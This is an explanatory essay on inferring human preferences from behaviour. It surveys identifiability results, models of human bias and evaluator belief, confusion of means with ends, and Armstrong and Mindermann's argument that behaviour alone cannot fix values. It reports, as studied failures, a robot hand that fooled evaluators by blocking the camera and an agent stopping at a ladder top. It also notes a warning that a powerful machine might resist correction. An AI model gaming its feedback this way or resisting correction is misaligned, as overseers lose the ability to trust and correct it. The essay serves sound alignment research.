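A machine can order Maya's coffee without identifying which of these people she is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) made this idea precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group reward functions that would produce the same data, and separately group those that would give the same result in the intended use. The data are good enough for that use if any two reward functions in the same data group also fall in the same use group, because every candidate then gives the same result, even if the true reward function remains unknown.

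They worked out what remains open, even with unlimited data, for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it leaves open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| The policy of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of an action | Yes |
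| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Shaping with equal potentials at every starting point, and rewards for moves that never come up | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons that can include single moves and stretches of any length | Rewards for impossible moves only | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons | At least the scale, and in some environments much more | Not always, if outcomes are uncertain |

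Error-free answers are less informative than noisy ones. Suppose Maya always says, correctly, that she prefers a dry ride to the bus and the bus to a soaking. Her answers fit values of 10, 8 and 2, but also 10, 3 and 2. She should cycle only if the chance of staying dry is above 75 per cent under the first set of values, or above 12.5 per cent under the second. If she is noisily rational instead, the frequency of her errors reveals how close two options are in value. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

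The table's last column also depends on the machine acting in the environment where it learned. Suppose Maya's bus has a seat for her half the time, and she values the bus at 1 on average and cycling at 2. She may value a seat at 4 and standing at −2, or value both at 1. In either case, she cycles. Then the company buys bigger buses, and the chance of a seat rises to 90 per cent. With the first pair of values, the bus is now worth 3.4 and she should take it, while with the second it is still worth 1. Other pairs with the same old average can give the new bus any value. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the probabilities of outcomes differ between the two environments, evidence of this kind puts no limit on the average reward of the affected actions.

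If Maya is rational, this result is the most serious obstacle to inferring her preferences, because people want machines to act in circumstances that the training data didn't cover. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it holds only if rewards can vary with an action's outcome. A designer could rule out this ambiguity by making reward depend only on the situation and the action, but Maya cares about the outcome, since she wants a seat. Observing her on both kinds of bus would help more, because two averages with different odds of a seat determine how much she values getting one and not getting one.

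Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test is too strict in another respect, because it counts any disagreement between candidates as a failure, even if acting on the wrong one would lose almost no reward. They measure that loss instead, and propose choosing whatever does best under the least favourable reward function in the feasible set. They also point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of that set and treat it as the true one.

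### Inferring mistakes and preferences together

Real people are forgetful and easily tempted, and they often act on false beliefs. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, responded by treating a person's biases and beliefs as further unknowns. If *b* stands for a combination of biases and beliefs, Bayes' theorem gives

P(R, b | choices) ∝ P(choices | R, b) × P(R) × P(b)

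For each combination of reward function and biases, the machine computes how a person with both would plan, then checks how well the plan fits what the observed person did.

In their main example, a simulated person walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. He ends up at the branch that is further from his starting point and on the way to the café. An optimal planner would not take this route, because one who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch. A model that assumes noisy rationality can only treat the route as a random error. A model that allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, explains it better as the result of setting out for the café and giving in to temptation on passing the shop. A person who takes a longer route to avoid the shop has the same tendency but has planned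 around it.

The researchers also showed human volunteers the same choices. Like the model, the volunteers explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour, and they seemed to allow for those departures when judging what the person preferred. This early demonstration used a toy neighbourhood and a short list of possible biases that the researchers supplied. It showed that a program can interpret some behaviour much as people do, but it didn't establish that people interpret that behaviour correctly.

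### When the model of the person is wrong

A bias missing from the list can do more harm than random error. Suppose Maya's employer will refund her cycling costs if she completes a tedious form within nine days. The refund is worth 5 to her, an evening spent on the form is worth −2, and she halves the value of anything later than today. On each of the first eight evenings, completing the form now is worth 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 to her, while completing it tomorrow is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so she waits. On the ninth evening she can't wait any longer, so she completes it.

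Suppose a machine's model leaves out this bias. It assumes that someone who wants the refund has a 20 per cent chance of putting the form off on any given evening, and someone who doesn't want it has an 80 per cent chance. Starting from even odds, the machine calculates after eight evenings of delay that the odds are 65,536 to 1 that she doesn't want the refund. When she completes the form on the ninth, the odds fall only to 16,384 to 1. A better model would also give a person who wants the refund an 80 per cent chance of waiting on each of the first eight evenings. Those evenings would then provide no evidence either way, and completing the form on the ninth would make the odds 4 to 1 that she wants the refund.

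Testing a model on its predictions may not expose the error. Suppose Maya spends 60 evenings on dull practice papers and takes a professional exam the next day. A model that assigns her a love of practice papers predicts her behaviour correctly on 60 days out of 61. A model that correctly represents her ambition but wrongly predicts that she will take two evenings off is right on only 59. If designers choose between the two by accuracy, they'll choose the first, and a system that used it to help her would give her more practice papers. Easily collected data can make this worse, since a log of her computer use would include the practice papers but probably not the exam or the job that followed.

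In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a wrong model of a person's biases harms reward inference and how much a right one helps. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism, an illusion of control and loss aversion by altering the equation that a perfect planner would use. A program then inferred their reward functions from their behaviour. When it treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias still worked better than assuming noisy rationality, even when the modelled strength was only roughly right.

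When the program knew the correct bias, it could infer preferences more easily from irrational people than from rational ones. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, every type of irrationality except loss aversion improved inference at some strength. In the paper's driving example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed, because overtaking gains nothing in the long run. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays put if she doesn't, so her behaviour reveals the preference.

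This is good evidence against the idea that mistakes only hide what people want. It is weaker evidence that real people's preferences can be inferred from their behaviour, because the simulations supplied the correct bias and a list of reward functions that included the true one.

Mistakes also change as people learn. In her first month in a new city, Maya may take slow routes because she doesn't know the fast ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve. It considers learners whose average regret shrinks towards zero and learners whose behaviour approaches noisy rationality. It proves guarantees for some methods of inference and proves that no guarantee is possible in other cases. A person needn't be good at pursuing her goals from the start for an observer to learn them, but the inference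 still depends heavily on assuming that she will eventually become good at it.

### What an evaluator believes happened

People who give feedback can also be wrong about what they are judging. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because it seemed to be holding a ball, when it was only between the ball and the camera. The robot learned from this approval to put its hand there.

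Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe events by their features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". If λ is the extent to which each feature is actually present, ε the extent to which the evaluator believes it is present, and *R* the value she gives it, then

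true value = Σ λ × R

feedback = Σ ε × R

where each sum runs over all the features. If an evaluator gives a score of 5 to a video in which she wrongly believes that the hand has grasped the ball, the ordinary method assigns 5 to holding a hand in front of a ball. A machine that knows her belief assigns 5 to grasping and 0 to what the robot did.

Some ambiguity can remain even when the machine knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly. Suppose that in every video she believes either that the hand both grasped and lifted the ball or that it did neither. From a score of 5, the machine can then infer only that grasping and lifting are worth 5 together. If the robot can grasp without lifting, the value of doing so is still unknown, and more videos of the same kind won't reveal it. A single video in which she believes that the hand grasped the ball without lifting it would resolve the ambiguity.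 More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur can be formed by adding and subtracting combinations that the evaluator believes she has seen.

The theorem requires a complete list of the features the evaluator cares about and a correct account of her beliefs. Lang and Forré concede that neither is available in practice. They show that a less exact model can suffice if it can represent everything the true one could, and they suggest building one from large pretrained models. If evaluators can't follow what a system has done, collecting scores from more evaluators would repeat the same error, so a theory of their beliefs at least targets the right problem.

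### Means mistaken for ends

Even someone with accurate beliefs often chooses something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. But if she prefers the taste of ice cream and chooses vegetables for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

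Marklund and colleagues show that a machine that values the means because of this confusion can produce the worst possible result. Their example has three states. An agent that tries to leave the common state has a small chance, say 1/15 at each step, of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, where the reward is 20. After the goal it returns to the common state.

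| State | True reward | Anticipated value, compared with the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

The intermediate state is unpleasant, but its anticipated value is high because the goal is one step away. The best policy keeps repeating the circuit. Each circuit takes 17 steps on average and yields a reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step.

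Suppose the learned reward is 87 per cent true reward and 13 per cent anticipated value. The intermediate state now scores about 1.31 and the goal about 19.85. Going round earns about 1.24 per step by this measure, less than staying in the intermediate state, so the agent stays there for ever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can achieve. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the chance to pursue it comes rarely enough.

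They also show how ordinary reward learning confuses anticipated values with rewards. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point and prefer the one that leads somewhere more promising. A standard method assumes they are comparing only the rewards within each step, so with unlimited data it learns the anticipated values and treats them as rewards. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

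In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) finds the same pattern in an experiment by Christiano and colleagues that used the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped.

Potential shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but without causing the same damage. The agent gains the ladder's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so it gets nothing extra for waiting at the top, whereas the faulty reward gives it more for every moment it stays there.

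Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the anticipated value of its final state, and to learn both from their choices. If the compared clips start in the same state, the choices still can't fully separate reward from anticipated value, because potential shaping can move some of one into the other without changing any choice. This doesn't change the best policy, so the remedy is promising if people do choose in this way. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example even a small remaining confusion between the two causes trouble. They have not shown how common such environments are. The danger is greatest where people can reach something valuable only rarely and a machine can stay indefinitely in an unrewarding state on the way to it.

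### What more data can settle

More data of the same kind reduces random error and also exposes some bad models. For example, a model that leaves out temptation assigns a low probability to a person walking past the nearer doughnut shop or completing a form on the last possible evening. But the machine can detect this flaw only if it has a better model for comparison.

Different kinds of data can remove much more of the ambiguity. Each has its own feasible set, and the true reward function must lie in all of them. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something that the other allows. Within one environment, most of the common sources leave similar ambiguities, so a machine would probably learn more from watching Maya on a different bus than from asking her new questions about the old one. No experiment can determine the unit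 in which reward is measured, but the unit doesn't matter for one person's choices.

More data will not correct an assumption that the machine holds fixed. If it treats Maya's procrastination as indifference, or an evaluator's false belief as approval of what really happened, further observations of the same kind will make it more confident in the wrong answer. Someone has to change the model, and there is no independent record of a person's preferences to check the new one against. Chan and colleagues therefore used simulated people. To score a program on real people, they would have needed to know what those people wanted, and any way of finding out would have relied on assumptions about how people's behaviour or answers reflect what they want.

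## The view that behaviour fixes preferences only with added value judgements

A machine that observes a real person has to infer both her preferences and her biases from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it can't do this without an added assumption that no amount of observation supplies. They call this a *normative assumption* because it concerns what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake.

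### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the best case, in which the machine has a complete model of Maya's world and of her policy π, including what she would do in situations that never come up. It can already predict everything she does, so observing her for longer would add no information. It still has to split π into a planner *p* and a reward function *R* for which *p(R)* = π.

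Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π from *R*. To prove it, let *p* be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so that *p(R)* = π for every *R*. Maya could hate bicycles and still ride one every day, if her planner's output doesn't depend on what she hates. The policy rules out planners that could never produce it, but no reward functions.

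Suppose Maya faces two situations with two actions in each, which makes four possible policies, and there are four candidate reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For each reward function, exactly 64 planners produce the policy we observed. If all planners were equally likely at the start, observing her policy would therefore not change the probability of any reward function. To learn anything about her rewards, we have to treat some planners as more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies, by itself, how they ought to be.

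Suppose every morning is dry, the evening forecast is either clear or wet, and Maya's policy is to cycle whatever the forecast. The natural explanation is that she wants to stay dry but forgets about the evening. Her values under this explanation, scaled to fit the range from −1 to 1 that Armstrong and Mindermann allow, are 1 for a dry ride, 0.8 for the bus and 0.2 for a soaking. The table compares this explanation with its exact reversal and with three *degenerate* pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann can construct for any policy. The last column shows what a machine would choose for her to earn the most reward.

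| Explanation | Planner | Reward, clear evening | Reward, wet evening | Best choices (clear, wet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Plans as if every evening will be clear | Cycle 1, bus 0.8 | Cycle 0.2, bus 0.8 | Cycle, bus |
| Indifferent | Cycles whatever the reward function | Cycle 0, bus 0 | Cycle 0, bus 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the highest immediate reward | Cycle 1, bus 0 | Cycle 1, bus 0 | Cycle, cycle |
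| Anti-greedy | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Cycle −1, bus 0 | Cycle −1, bus 0 | Bus, bus |
| Natural, reversed | Plans as if every evening will be clear, then takes the worst option | Cycle −1, bus −0.8 | Cycle −0.2, bus −0.8 | Bus, cycle |

The greedy pair describes a perfectly rational Maya who cares only about doing whatever she in fact does. The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward function, and the two negations cancel, so she still cycles. Negating both parts of the natural explanation gives a Maya who would most like to be soaked and always picks what she expects to like least.

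All five explanations predict that she cycles every day, but the four with non-zero rewards recommend all four possible combinations of choices.

### How bad a wrong guess could be

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied machines whose reward signal might be corrupted. The regret of a policy π under a reward function *R* is

Reg(π, R) = V(best policy, R) − V(π, R)

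where V is the total reward that a policy can expect. The theorem states that, for any policy π the machine might adopt,

max Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R) over all R and all policies π′

Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum possible regret. This is because every reward function *R* has an opposite, −*R*, under which each policy's score is negated. The policy's regrets under *R* and −*R* therefore add up to the difference between the best and worst policies' scores under *R*, so at least one of the regrets must be at least half that difference.

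Suppose the machine has to choose between cycling and the bus for Maya on one wet evening, knowing only that each is worth between −1 and 1. If it picks the bus, its regret could be 2, the largest possible, because the bus may be worth −1 and cycling 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other method can guarantee less.

This bound describes what the machine can't rule out, not how likely a bad outcome is. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper pointed out that the theorem was not really new, since a planner nobody understands plays the same role as a corrupted reward signal. The reviewer thought the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

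### Why simplicity does not settle it

Learning theorists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. The standard way round them is to start by giving simpler hypotheses a higher probability, which is a version of Occam's razor. If every sequence of days were equally likely, a thousand sunrises would be no evidence that there will be another, but a learner that favours simple hypotheses can learn a great deal. One might hope that the simplest pair of planner and reward function will be the sensible one.

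Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Degenerate pairs do well by this measure. A program can produce the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for anything else. If the simplest compatible pair took a million bits and these steps added 200, the resulting degenerate pair would need at most 1,000,200.

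As with Oesterheld's prior, length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the natural explanation of Maya and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Switching between two languages changes complexities by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. To exclude rigged languages, Armstrong and Mindermann define a language as *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own reversal, never adds more than *c* bits. The conversions use only elementary operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function, finding the action with the highest reward, or inserting a minus sign, which take very little code in ordinary programming languages. How small *c* has to be is a matter of judgement, and what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open problem.

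Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising slow programs may not exclude the greedy planner. It seems to run Maya's whole policy once for every action it compares, but a planner that can read the reward function's code could recognise the policy inside it and run that once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would allow a reward of zero, which is the simplest possible, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone would allow the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three standard degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Maya is indifferent on clear days and greedy on wet ones.

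### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are at most *c* bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair, and every compatible pair differs in complexity from its reversal by at most *c* bits. The correct explanation of Maya's behaviour is therefore about as simple as one with exactly the opposite reward function.

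The argument is complete only if the sensible explanation is well above the minimum, which they only conjecture. They call an explanation sensible if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. Nobody can define that agreement exactly, and doing so would come close to solving the original problem.

They support the conjecture in three ways. The first is that a sensible explanation contains a great deal of detail about bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person must include the size of such effects in every situation. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because they treat the person as either never making a mistake or making the same one at every step.

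Which explanation seems sensible also depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of Maya's mistakes would therefore reflect the judge as well as Maya. People have also tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years and have not found a simple method. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this failure as indicative, but not as proof.

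Critics reply that none of this shows the sensible explanation to be more complex than the degenerate pairs. The sensible explanation is certainly complex, but so is Maya's policy, which comes from a human brain, and the explanation might be the shortest way of generating that policy. In that case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, since a program would have to generate the policy and then construct a pair from it. An explanation can also contain more information than a policy without being more complex. A program that prints a million digits of π contains information that the digits don't, such as which method it uses, but is still far shorter than the digits.

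Armstrong's side replies that we can calculate both Maya's policy and her bias in every situation from the sensible pair, so the pair must be at least as complex as the shortest program that produces both. That program is longer than one for the policy alone unless there is some simple way to get the biases from the policy, and nobody has found such a way. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question, because if the critics are right, the shortest program for the policy already contains the biases. Still, the critics' hypothesis seems unlikely, because it requires evolution to have built brains in which the components for wanting and planning are so cleanly separated that no shorter description of the behaviour exists.

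The reviewer also raised a more technical weakness, the size of *c*. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. An explanation 200 bits longer than its rival is about 10⁶⁰ times less likely, even though both count as near the minimum when *c* is 200. A machine that could find the shortest program might still choose the sensible explanation if it happened to be the simplest.

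The reversal result is harder to rebut. The reversed explanation need not be longer, despite its two extra minus signs, because a program that minimises costs is no longer than one that maximises benefits. If the shortest description of Maya's brain happened to be a cost-minimising program, a machine that labelled the cost function as her reward function would get her preferences backwards. The machine could not use simplicity to choose the right label.

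### Why good prediction is not enough

Occam's razor fails here, although it works well in science. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No data could favour one theory over the other, and the choice makes no difference to prediction. The rival explanations of Maya's behaviour also predict equally well, but it matters greatly to her which one a machine acts on. The choice between the physical theories would matter too if someone wanted to make the angels happy.

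Critics respond that science does need more than prediction. To say what would have happened if things had started differently, a physicist has to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions. A physicist could also do this in a degenerate way, by positing an empty beginning and a "law" that lists everything that has ever happened. If physicists can use simplicity to find the right division, perhaps we can use it to find the right one in a person. However, experiments give physicists some evidence about what happens from other starting points. Maya's policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann define it, already includes her behaviour in every hypothetical situation, and the five explanations in the table still agree on all of that behaviour.

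A participant in a discussion of Armstrong's essay gives a realistic example. A person drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. He may prefer not to depend on coffee and drink it out of weakness. Or he may want whatever would make him happiest once he had tried it, in which case avoiding heroin is a mistake. Either view of his preferences predicts all his behaviour when combined with a suitable account of his irrationality, but a machine that acted on the second would offer him heroin.

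Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the theorems. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of Maya would only let the machine imitate her, including her forgotten forecasts, so the usual approach of making a model more accurate is not enough. To do better than she does, the machine also needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can leave out the right parts of her behaviour. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". He allows that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

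Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated the cost of confusing preferences with weaknesses. Their program recommends one video a day to each user from a choice of 1,000. The chance that someone watches a video to the end is

exp(−d² − e²)

where *d* is the distance between the video's content and the user's preferences, and *e* is the distance between its tricks, such as cliffhangers, and the user's susceptibility to them. If we swapped the labels "preferences" and "susceptibility", the formula would make the same predictions about who watches what.

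With a system that had knowledge of both and was optimised only for completed views, users finished about 77 per cent of the videos but lost an average of 2.4 units of value a day compared with doing something else. With a system that always chose the video closest to their preferences, they finished only about 46 per cent but gained about 3 units. The amounts depend on numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose for the simulation, but a designer who saw only the viewing records would have judged the harmful system better.

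### How people read one another

Maya's friends easily conclude that she forgot the forecast, even though they have seen less of her behaviour than the imaginary machine and have no theory of complexity. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so the friends' success only seems to refute the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. Her friends assume that people dislike being cold and wet, and that someone who forgets a forecast in the morning hasn't thereby chosen to ride home in the rain.

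Dennett describes a similar habit, the intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict what it will do. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong distinguishes this from a preference stance, which we take to find out which preferences to satisfy. The best description of Maya for one purpose need not be the best for the other.

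Gorman and Armstrong express the need for these assumptions as H(R, p) > H(π), where H measures how much there is to learn about something. In the example with 256 planners and four reward functions, specifying both the planner and the reward function takes 10 bits if all combinations are equally likely. Her policy supplies only two of those bits, so something else has to supply enough of the rest to identify her rewards. In machine-learning terms, a system can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour alone and needs at least some examples in which a person has marked what is a preference or a mistake.

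Developers may add such assumptions without noticing. Gorman and Armstrong point out that a programmer who corrects an "obvious error" in the data has already judged what someone meant to do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the impossibility result as a difficulty for learning from demonstrations, but learning from people's comparisons of options also requires an assumption about how they arrive at their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested with human participants whether people can be led to express their preferences in the way the algorithm assumes. If they can, their answers will fit the model better, but someone still has to decide that answers given in this way are the right ones to learn from.

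A few obvious assumptions might be enough to infer preferences from behaviour. One reader, responding to an essay by Armstrong, describes picking up a knife and making a sandwich with it instead of stabbing himself. Any reward function that favours the stabbing is surely wrong, and a few such examples would eliminate a great many others. The reader proposes a scoring rule that rewards explanations for simplicity and for matching human choices, both through the planner and directly through the reward function. Armstrong agrees that constraints like these remove many bad candidates but doubts that they leave only good ones. For example, the greedy explanation of Maya would get an excellent score, because her reward function is very simple, it is highest for exactly what she does, and she pursues it perfectly. Acting on this explanation would still leave her to get soaked. Each time a designer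 adds an example to exclude another bad candidate, he specifies more of the answer himself.

### Speech, brains and evolution

Speech is behaviour too, so Maya's complete policy already includes everything she would say. If she says "I wish I'd looked at the forecast", her remark seems to be direct evidence for telling a mistake from a preference, but the greedy explanation can fit it by adding a reward for making it. We reject that explanation because we assume that people who say such things usually mean them. This is usually an excellent assumption, but it is still an assumption, and it needs exceptions for politeness, lying and self-deception.

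Looking inside the brain is more promising, because two systems with the same policy can work in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice may call because she wants money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to charm Bob by losing to him and has concluded from his confidence that she will. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when they are good or when they are bad.

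The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so it doesn't cover this approach. But the approach only works if we know what the parts of the procedure mean. Neurons don't come with names like "chance of winning", as variables in a computer program may. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong considers a diagram of a mind with boxes for beliefs, preferences and the selection of actions. If someone erases the labels, there is more than one way to put them back. We could swap "beliefs" and "preferences", or shrink both to thin channels and count almost the whole brain as the part that selects actions. The second option is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than the sensible labelling because it has fewer boundaries to specify.

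Sometimes even knowing every step of a system's program doesn't settle what it wants. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may like the first button and have its will overridden by the switch, it may like the second and be freed from an obligation by the switch, or the switch may change which button it likes. All three accounts are consistent with the agent's full program.

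This matters in practice because people are open to similar interference, from advertising to drugs. If an assistant persuades Maya to give up cycling, it may have changed what she wants or caused her to act against it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides someone's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret by her own reward function. But applying this test requires already knowing her reward function. They also admit that the test has no natural baseline, so a machine that failed to make Maya perfectly rational would count as overriding her preferences.

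Evolution is another clue, since we can guess that a creature shaped by natural selection wants food, safety and company. But Christiano thinks that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is reproductive success, and that nobody is looking for that answer. To infer Maya's preferences from evolutionary history, we have to know which evolved tendencies count as wants, and people's good sense of that doesn't come from biology.

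Another proposal from the discussion of Armstrong's essay is for a machine to model Maya as a physical object, with a body, a history and a brain, rather than only as a source of choices. The machine could then describe that object as having desires, plans, beliefs and limitations, and her desires would be whatever plays the role of desires in this description. A single model would have to account for her choices, her tiredness, her conversations and her resemblance to other people, which would leave less room for arbitrary explanations. This is the most attractive of the replies, and the participant who suggested it is fairly optimistic that a preference for simple models would then work. Designers would still have to supply the concepts of desires and limitations and specify what role a desire plays, so the proposal needs normative assumptions, though perhaps only a few very general ones.

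### Borrowing the assumptions people share

Armstrong accepts that value learning needs such assumptions and proposes to take them from people. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People largely agree about when someone is angry, and that being drunk impairs judgement. So designers need to extract the assumptions people already use and give them to the machine, without having to derive the right ones from philosophical principles.

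Some of these assumptions are easy to state. Armstrong suggests that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that a sudden change in preferences usually accompanies a personal crisis, and that shouting and a red face are signs of anger. Gorman and Armstrong add rules for settling conflicts within a person, such as giving moral values priority over tastes. They think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand, and expect programmers to try some assumptions, see what the machine does, and revise them. They warn that a machine that became powerful partway through this process would have the wrong goals and might resist further correction.

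Nobody knows how many assumptions the machine would need. In Armstrong's optimistic case, a few are enough for it to grasp how people understand one another, and it can then work out the rest. In his pessimistic case, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a large collection of examples won't separate them. He regards this as a question for experiment.

Armstrong argues that it is easier to learn how people judge one another's preferences than to learn the preferences themselves, because the method, once learned, would apply to everyone, whereas learning one person's values tells us little about the next person's. He also claims that these shared judgements are part of what *defines* human values. On his view, there is no fact about Maya's preferences, independent of all such judgements, for a machine to discover, but there are facts about how people model one another.

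The most serious objection is that this moves the problem without reducing it. A friend's judgements about Maya are also behaviour, and the friend makes mistakes too. If he says that Maya enjoys the rain, he may be applying his assumptions correctly or incorrectly. To tell which, a machine would need to separate his method of judging from his errors in using it, and the impossibility result applies here just as it does to Maya's cycling. When a critic raised this objection, Armstrong conceded that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting basic preferences, but maintained that both are possible.

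The same critic raised the case of a judge who is wrong. Suppose the friend thinks Maya wants a promotion, but would conclude after more reflection that she wants to be left alone. A machine that copies his present judgement will copy his error. It ought to allow for his limited information, which requires a theory of *his* limitations.

Armstrong responds by starting from people's mental models, which are more specific than judgements. In these models, people imagine situations and label some outcomes as better or worse than others. He treats each labelled model as a small piece of preference, and hopes that neuroscience will eventually detect these pieces. His normative assumption is that the pieces, suitably combined, are what the person prefers. Some of them concern other preferences, as when Maya wishes that she cared less about money. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's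 research agenda v0.9*, he would sort the pieces by level, combine them from the top down, and end with a utility function over whole histories of the world. He is reluctant to discard any piece entirely, even one that the person's higher-level preferences would overrule, because he fears that a process that routinely discards pieces could lead to any result.

This is an advance on inferring everything from choices, because it specifies what kind of thing a machine should look for. It also makes the remaining difficulties easier to see. If Maya can vividly imagine what her sister wants, her brain contains a model of her sister with its own labels, and the machine must not count those as Maya's. Maya's own labels belong to her picture of the world, which may be mistaken, so a machine that knows more would have to translate them. Someone also has to decide whether a reflex expresses a value.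 The critic expected most neuroscientists to say they could not identify such models now or within ten years, but still considered this the most promising approach to value learning.

Christiano is less hopeful that a better science of the mind will supply the missing assumptions. He can imagine it explaining what people really want, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined".

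## The view that people have no complete set of true preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are consistent with two different accounts of Maya. She may have a definite set of preferences that her behaviour doesn't reveal, or she may have no definite set at all. People who favour the second account accept that she wants to stay dry, to earn a living and to see her friends. But they deny that these wants are part of a complete ranking of everything that could happen to her, one that exists before anyone decides how to describe her and that a machine could find if it searched thoroughly enough.

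### The choices behind any inference

Charlie Steiner argues for this account in a series of essays on value learning that ends with *Goodhart*. He starts from the fact that a person is a physical object. Human bodies act like agents only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. To infer preferences from such an object, someone has to make at least five choices. The table gives two reasonable options for each choice in Maya's case.

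| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which physical system has the preferences | Maya's body | Maya together with the diary and reminders she relies on |
| Which circumstances count | A restful Sunday | A rushed Monday |
| How to get from the system to preferences | Believe what she says | Go by what she does |
| How to resolve conflicts | Follow the want that is stronger at the time | Follow the want she would rather have |
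| How to extrapolate to new circumstances | She will still want to cycle | She will still want whatever cycling gave her |

If these were the only possible answers, there would be 32 ways to infer Maya's preferences. All of them would imply that she dislikes being soaked, but some would lead an assistant to act differently. If she says on Sunday that she will cycle all week and then takes the bus on Monday, an assistant that goes by her stated plan would leave her travel arrangements alone, while one that goes by her behaviour would buy her a bus pass.

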